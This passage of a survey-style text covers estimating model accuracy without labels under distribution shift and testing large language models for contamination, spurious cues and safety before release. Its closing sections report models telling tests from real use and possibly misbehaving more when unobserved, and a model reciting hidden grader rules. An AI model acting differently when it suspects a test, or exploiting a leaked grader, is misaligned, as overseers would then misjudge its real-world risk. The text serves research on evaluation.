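| New | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.57, 0.51 | 0.73 |

A threshold of 0.70 leaves eight of the ten old images above it, matching the accuracy of 80%. Five of the ten new images are above 0.70, so the estimate is 50%. The difference of confidences gives 80 − (83 − 73) = 70%, and average confidence gives 73%. The threshold method assumes only that the number of images above the threshold equals the number the model gets right in the new domain, as it does in the old one. They don't have to be the same images.

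Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracies. The table shows the average error in percentage points, after they had recalibrated each model on old-domain data:

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variants of ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews, new authors | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
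| Animals, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The last two rows come from tests in which a class such as "dog" contains breeds absent from training. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions.

Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which a stable feature fully determines the label, but the classifier uses an unstable feature as well. In this case, thresholded confidence estimates accuracy exactly, however much the unstable feature's reliability changes. The classifier errs only when the two features conflict, and its low-confidence answers come from the same conflicts, so errors and low-confidence answers increase together. The method can overestimate accuracy if the range of the stable feature shrinks in the new domain.

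All three methods would fail for a model that follows the colour rule in Coloured MNIST. The mix of colours doesn't change, so the model is as confident on the new images as on the old ones. Any estimate based on its confidence would stay at 85% while its accuracy falls to 10%.

### Using agreement between models

Accuracy can also be estimated by comparing two models with each other. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. On ordinary test data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so an evaluator could estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate without labels.

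Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose that 70% of networks trained this way call a certain kind of image a dog and 30% call it a cat, and that 70% of these images show dogs and the rest show cats. Two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, and one random network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If only 40% of such images showed dogs in a new domain, the error rate would be 54%, but the networks would still disagree 42% of the time.

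For pretrained networks on the picture styles of PACS, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of training and test styles, but not for three pairs, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when an evaluator most needs the estimate. Checking calibration in a new domain requires labels.

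*Agreement-on-the-Line* avoids the need for calibration. It measures how often each pair of networks agrees in the old domain and in the new one, and fits a line to these pairs of figures in probits. When accuracy follows a linear trend, the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept. For ImageNet-V2, they were 0.972 and −0.274 for agreement, and 0.946 and −0.309 for accuracy. PNASNet's ImageNet accuracy is 0.950 in probits, so the agreement line predicts

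Φ(0.972 × 0.950 − 0.274) = 74.2%

Recht and colleagues measured 72.2% using labels.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others in the new domain. Its average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven of the eight datasets with a linear trend, and 3.9 on the eighth. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where the trend is weak, the errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points. A low R² for the agreement line can indicate this problem without labels, a check that the confidence methods lack. The R² was 0.23 for Camelyon17 and 0.42 for the wildlife cameras, but at least 0.97 for the other six shifts in the main analysis.

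The method needs several models, though checkpoints from a single training run were enough to estimate accuracy with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests. Networks that learned the same shortcut also agree when they are wrong. For example, two models that classify only by colour would agree on every image in both domains of Coloured MNIST.

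### Using another model's answers as labels

Disagreement is more informative if the second model is accurate in the new domain. If it is wrong on 5% of the new images, then its rate of disagreement with the tested model is within five points of the tested model's error rate. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, look for such "check models" as follows:

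1. Train a network to be accurate on the labelled old data, while making its internal features follow similar distributions in both domains.
2. Train it further to disagree with the tested model on as many new inputs as possible, as long as it still meets the conditions in step 1.
3. Use the resulting disagreement rate as the estimate of the tested model's error.

Step 2 makes the estimate cautious by treating the least favourable check model as correct. For models transferred between digit datasets, the estimate was off by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 40.6 for a difference of confidences and 45.0 for an estimate based on Ben-David and colleagues' bound. For photographs of objects, the three average errors were 3.4, 10.6 and 28.1 points.

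The method assumes that a model that meets the conditions in step 1 will be accurate in the new domain. Those conditions concern only how the features are distributed, not how they relate to the label, so they are weaker than the invariance that makes a feature stable. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, a very flexible network aligns the two domains perfectly but swaps the classes, so it is wrong on every input from the new domain. Matching features can also cause errors when the class proportions change. If cancers fall from 20% to 2% of lesions, the network can match the old distribution only by making some harmless lesions look like cancers. Since red and green are equally common in both domains of Coloured MNIST, a check model could also meet the conditions while relying on colour.

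Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, instead use CLIP, an outside model trained on captioned images, as the reference. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to resemble the tested model's, combine the two sets with more weight on the more confident model, and measure how well the tested model agrees with the combination. As in thresholded confidence, a threshold from the old domain turns these agreement scores into an estimated error rate.

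Across 18 groups of image tests, the CLIP-based method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points. The best earlier method, COTT, had an error of 6.7. It uses optimal transport to compare the model's predictions in the new domain with the label frequencies in the old one. The error was 8.5 for thresholded confidence, 12.7 for the difference of confidences and 14.9 for disagreement between two networks. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raised the CLIP-based method's error only to 8.1 points, so CLIP's knowledge can't explain all of the method's advantage over those three methods. On digits, where CLIP was little help, the method's error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence.

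Other recent work refines the reweighting approach. *Entropic Projection Alignment* looks for a distribution that matches chosen statistics of the new inputs while staying as close as possible to the old distribution, and reports error estimates 30 to 70% better than those of earlier methods. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an estimator that learns from other models how changes in a model's outputs relate to its performance. It is designed partly to give a calibrated interval around each estimate, rather than only a single predicted accuracy.

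### A comparison on 29 datasets

Papers that introduce these methods often test them on artificially distorted images. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), Yu, Li and colleagues compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The shifts included distortions and changes in picture style, background, camera location, hospital, time and demographic group. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Many earlier studies had reported correlations above 0.95, but only among models of the same architecture.

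Four methods did best overall. One of them, neighbourhood invariance, measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. "Agreement" is the method from *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
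| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| PACS, new styles | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
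| Chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

A negative correlation means that the models predicted to do best tended to do worst. In the last three rows, the test set is the group on which an unstable feature misleads the models. For example, most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so the models tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. COTT has a further problem on these groups because it assumes that the class proportions hardly change, and each group contains only one class.

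When Yu, Li and colleagues tested PACS one class at a time, without a strong unstable association, five methods still had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, so having only one class is not enough to cause a general failure. The methods therefore do worst where a crossed test would be most useful, and they are not a reliable way to find a suspected shortcut.

A high rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true values, since a method could rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points. The correlation can also be high mostly because the method separates good models from bad ones, even if it ranks the good ones poorly. On one NICO++ test, thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.95 across all models but 0.46 among the ten it rated highest, and a developer would normally choose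 among those ten.

### Spending a small labelling budget

It is often affordable to label a few hundred examples from the new domain and check an accuracy estimate directly. If a model's accuracy is about 80%, 250 randomly chosen examples measure it to within ±5.0 points and 400 to within ±3.9, at 95% confidence. These margins require no assumption about the shift. Fewer labels give only a rough estimate. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026), the two estimators compared on CIFAR-100 had typical errors of 9 to 10 points with 20 labels and 5 to 7 points with 80.

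Label-free estimates can help an evaluator decide where to collect labels. Suppose a company wants to use a model at ten new hospitals and can pay for 1,000 labels. An equal split gives each hospital 100 labels and a margin of error of ±7.8 points. The evaluator could instead label 40 random cases at every hospital, which is enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 50%, and divide the other 600 labels between the two hospitals where the estimates are lowest or the methods disagree most. Those two hospitals would have margins of about ±4.3 points. The 40 labels at every hospital are necessary because a model can fail even where every label-free estimate looks good.

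Confidence can also help the evaluator choose which cases to label within a hospital. Suppose the model has low confidence on 30% of the images, and the evaluator labels 150 of these and 150 of the others. If accuracy is 55% in the first group and 95% in the second, overall accuracy is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 95% = 83%, with a margin of ±3.4 points. With 300 images chosen at random from the whole hospital, the margin would be ±4.3 points. If confidence were misleading, the weighted estimate would still be valid, but less precise. Averaging the 300 results without weights would give 75%, which is too low because low-confidence images make up half the sample but only 30% of the hospital's images.

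Prediction-powered inference combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Suppose a method guesses whether the model is right on each of 10,000 unlabelled images, and the guesses give an accuracy of 84%. On 300 labelled images, the guesses give 83%, but the true figure is 76%. The evaluator subtracts the seven-point difference from 84% and reports 77%. If the model's accuracy is about 80% and the guesses are correct for 90% of images, this can narrow the margin of error from ±4.5 points with the labelled images alone to about ±3.7. Guesses that are correct for only 70% of images would widen it to about ±6.2, unless the evaluator gives them less weight. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that if the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions, the evaluator has to specify which distribution the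 result should describe. Labelled cases from the old hospital therefore can't simply replace random ones from the new hospital.

The same labels can be used to learn where the old model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a small "audit model" to predict whether the old model's answer is correct. This can take fewer labels than retraining the old model, for example if the old model's reliability simply declines as one measurement rises.

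A small random audit still measures rare errors poorly. At the district hospital in the skin-cancer example, 300 random patients would include only about six with cancer, too few to show that the model misses 40% of cancers.

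## Test distributions for large language models

The methods described so far start from training data that the evaluator knows or can at least sample. A large language model learns from much of the public web, and its developer usually keeps the exact training data secret. Fomin could hold out one of 18 prompt datasets because he had chosen the training data himself, but someone testing a chat model can't be sure that any published test was left out of the model's training data. According to *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025), developers may use up nearly all public human text between 2026 and 2032, which would make it even harder to guarantee that test material is unseen.

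A test set can be identified as out of distribution for a model only if the model's training data are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore trains a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tests it on text with typos added. A model trained on the web would already have seen typos. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* checked whether two families of language models had seen its test sets during pretraining, and most checks were inconclusive, even though one family's training data are open. It also found that models that did well on one shifted test did not reliably do well on another. One fine-tuned model reached 86.0% accuracy on one new set of sentence pairs and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another.

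A model can look robust merely because the test resembles its pretraining data, as happened with the photographs in PACS. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes the users' goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule in the target distribution, so changing any of them is a shift even if the questions stay the same.

### Leaked test items

Contamination is overlap between the test and the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four recent base models, which have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if it had not been in the input and the output contained the whole question, any answer options and the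 reference answer.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 1%. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 when every leaked item was marked wrong, and it dropped from first place to last among the four models.

The adjusted score is a lower limit, because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but those figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86.5% of the others, a difference of only six points. The 86.5% may itself be inflated, since the model may have trained on questions that it didn't reproduce. The original score is therefore unreliable, but these results don't show how much too high it is.

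### Questions written after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training data ended. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, compared nine models on puzzles from a public website, including 56 posted in May and June 2026:

| Model | Stated end of training data | Puzzles up to 2020 | Puzzles from May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 76.7% | 66.7% |
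| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K3 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 54.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 or earlier | 29.6% | 19.6% |

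Every model did worse on the new puzzles than on the old ones. The models may have memorised the old puzzles, or the new ones may be harder, and Sharma and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. If memorisation were the main cause, the six models that can't have seen the new puzzles should have lost more points than the three that might have seen them. Instead, the six lost 11 points on average and the three lost 15. Each model's drop has a standard error of about eight points, so only the three largest drops are clearly different from zero.

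Other comparisons are also mixed. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoff, but the largest decline was about four points. Outdated medical knowledge could explain some of the decline, since a new case may depend on a new guideline. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, also found no consistent decline when it compared tasks of similar difficulty.

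New questions therefore remove the problem of exposure during training but introduce a shift in date. Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same questions, as in the table, helps to separate the effects of exposure and date. New questions are also needed constantly, because each new model's training data may include last year's test.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Another approach is to change a known question so that a memorised answer is wrong but the solution method stays the same. "Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs" might become "Omar buys 4 boxes of 15 eggs". GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each. It reported that 25 models were less accurate on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

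*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so they are not independent. An analysis that allowed for this found a significant change in only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder and accounted for about half of the remaining significant results. A template needs to keep the difficulty constant as well as the method, and evaluators can check this by comparing the size of the numbers before running any model.

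The re-analysis covers small open models several generations old, and it leaves out a harder GSM-Symbolic variant that adds an irrelevant detail to the question. If a question about the price of ten apples mentions that three are green, the answer stays the same, but a model that uses every number will get it wrong. This is a contrastive test of whether the model ignores irrelevant details, while changing the names and numbers mainly tests for memorised wording.

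*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for current models on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops are substantial, but the altered tasks required new solutions, so they may have been harder even for a model that had never seen the originals.

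The content of a model's answers can be stronger evidence than its score. When the same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, on nine tasks it stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden grading program that neither the instructions nor the tools had revealed. Its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, and a capable model might guess some rules. But guessing is a less likely explanation after a further experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which the model still followed a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

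### Fine-tuning with a known shift

Researchers can't control a large model's pretraining, but they can choose its fine-tuning examples. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned two models to write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought. They trained each model on 30,000 mathematics problems and then tested it on GSM8K. In three versions of the experiment, they selected training problems that differed from GSM8K in their keywords, the number of reasoning steps or the size of the answer.

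| Fine-tuning problems | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random selection | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Different size of answer | 38.7% | 79.1% |

The largest loss was 2.6 points. This suggests that the models learned a method that carries over to other topics and sizes, but the shifts may have been mild, because the training problems belong to the same family as GSM8K. The shift is also known only relative to the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5 solved 64% of the test problems before fine-tuning, so it had evidently learned much of the skill during pretraining.

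An artificial task allowed a more severe shift. The model had to apply a series of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of Greek letters. After training on three-step problems with every intermediate result written out, it solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. A model trained to give only the final answer solved 75.9% of the three-step problems and 5.1% of the nine-step ones.

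Longer chains offer more chances for error, but that explains only a small part of the first model's decline. If each step had remained as reliable as in the three-step problems, it would have solved 0.993³ = 98% of the nine-step ones. The individual steps must have become less reliable in longer problems. Liang and colleagues derive a bound that allows for both effects. For a chain of T steps,

risk of the final answer ≤ c × Σ (R_i + d_i), summed over i = 1, …, T

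where R_i is the risk on step i in the training distribution, and d_i is the largest change in that risk, for any model under consideration, when the step comes from the new distribution. The constant c depends on the length of a step but not on the number of steps. As in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the distance term can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. The formula does show why testing single steps on familiar problems isn't enough.

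### Misleading details in photographs

Evaluators also can't list the unstable associations in training data they have never seen. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. SpuriVerse tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One example is a photograph of a person with an umbrella in visible sunshine, which a model may describe as rainy. The researchers built the test as follows:

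1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly in existing image tests.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 mistakes that a misleading detail might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading detail and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all 20.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the detail. This left 124 questions.

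With only ten pictures of each kind, some questions could pass step 4 by chance. A model that is 80% accurate on both kinds would show the gap needed to pass about 8% of the time, so with three models, each harmless detail has at most a 24% chance of passing. But 64% of the questions passed, so most of the details probably mislead at least one model.

Across 15 models released up to 2025, accuracy on the original photographs ranged from 15% to 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. The comparison with guessing is unfair because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a better guide. The best model, o4-mini, scored 51% on pictures with misleading details and 82% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These scores don't describe the models of late 2026.

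Fine-tuning partly fixed the weakness. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures covering some of the associations, then tested it on photographs covering others. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. The associations that mislead the model in unusual pictures presumably help it in typical ones, just as colour helped in Coloured MNIST's training domains.

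### The same harmful content in another task

Changing the task can change what a score measures. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) took four tests for toxic or harmful output and asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. The harmful count rose for every model on DoNotAnswer, a set of harmful requests, and on the hateful half of ToxiGen, a set of statements about minorities. About 6 to 100 items changed from harmless to harmful for each one that changed the other way. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the outputs of two models shifted strongly from harmful to harmless.

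Part of the increase may come from the scoring. DoNotAnswer counts how often a model refuses. A neutral summary such as "The user wants to know how to forge a passport" isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone forge one. An evaluator who moves a test to a new task has to check that the scoring rule still measures the same thing.

Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts for finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering. On RealToxicityPrompts, where models continue a text, the automatic scorer then flagged fewer responses in all four domains. The responses may have been less toxic, the rewriting may have softened the prompts, or the scorer may have missed insults in technical language. Gugg and colleagues favour the last explanation, but people would need to label a sample of the responses to confirm it.

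### Tests drawn from real conversations

Hand-written tests favour situations in which developers expect trouble, so, as OpenAI notes, they may say little about how often it occurs in ordinary use. Developers with many users can draw their test from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

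1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, each with the conversation up to that point.
2. Delete everything after the message and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a fixed automatic grader to count the known kinds.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

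The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 84% of cases. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor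 of about 2.5.

Privacy limits which conversations can enter the sample. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, and for technical reasons any conversation with an attached file. People may discuss different things in those settings, and the sample can't show how the model behaves there. If the excluded conversations make up 20% of the total and the misbehaviour rate in the rest is 10 per 100,000, then without further assumptions the overall rate could be anywhere from 8 to 20,008 per 100,000.

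What users ask also changes with news events, school holidays and new features. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations, but even those are reactions to the old model, and a more capable one may attract requests that nobody has tried before. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares the task to monitoring a changing system, because a model's answers influence what its users do next.

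Rare failures are still hard to find by sampling. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Agents are also hard to test because the test has to imitate the tools they use to act on files or websites. In a study of OpenAI's internal coding agents, a judge model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original code and records of earlier sessions.

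Outside evaluators rarely have access to such conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

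### When a model can recognise a test

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99 to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that other leading models also distinguish tests from real use far better than chance.

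If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the test becomes a separate domain, marked by cues that are rare in deployment, and its results may not carry over. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that acting on such cues could invalidate the link between a test and deployment. According to OpenAI, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

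The bias can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as real and 0.2% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones as tests, the measured rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.22%. The rate in real use is 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.91%, almost nine times as high. A test could also overstate the rate, if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game and does things it wouldn't do for a real user.

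Those percentages assume that a model acts on every cue it could detect, which is unlikely. Evaluators can look for an effect by monitoring how often a model mentions being tested while it works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety tests and real use, and treats a high rate in the tests as a sign that the scenarios are unrealistic. It adds that a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it, so silence does not show that the cue had no effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

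A test can still be valid if the model remarks that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. If real users bring the same tasks, those tasks will raise the same suspicion in use, so the test can still be representative. Some users do bring such tasks. For example, many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Cues in the environment, such as an implausibly tidy set of files, occur only in the test, and the evaluator has to remove them.
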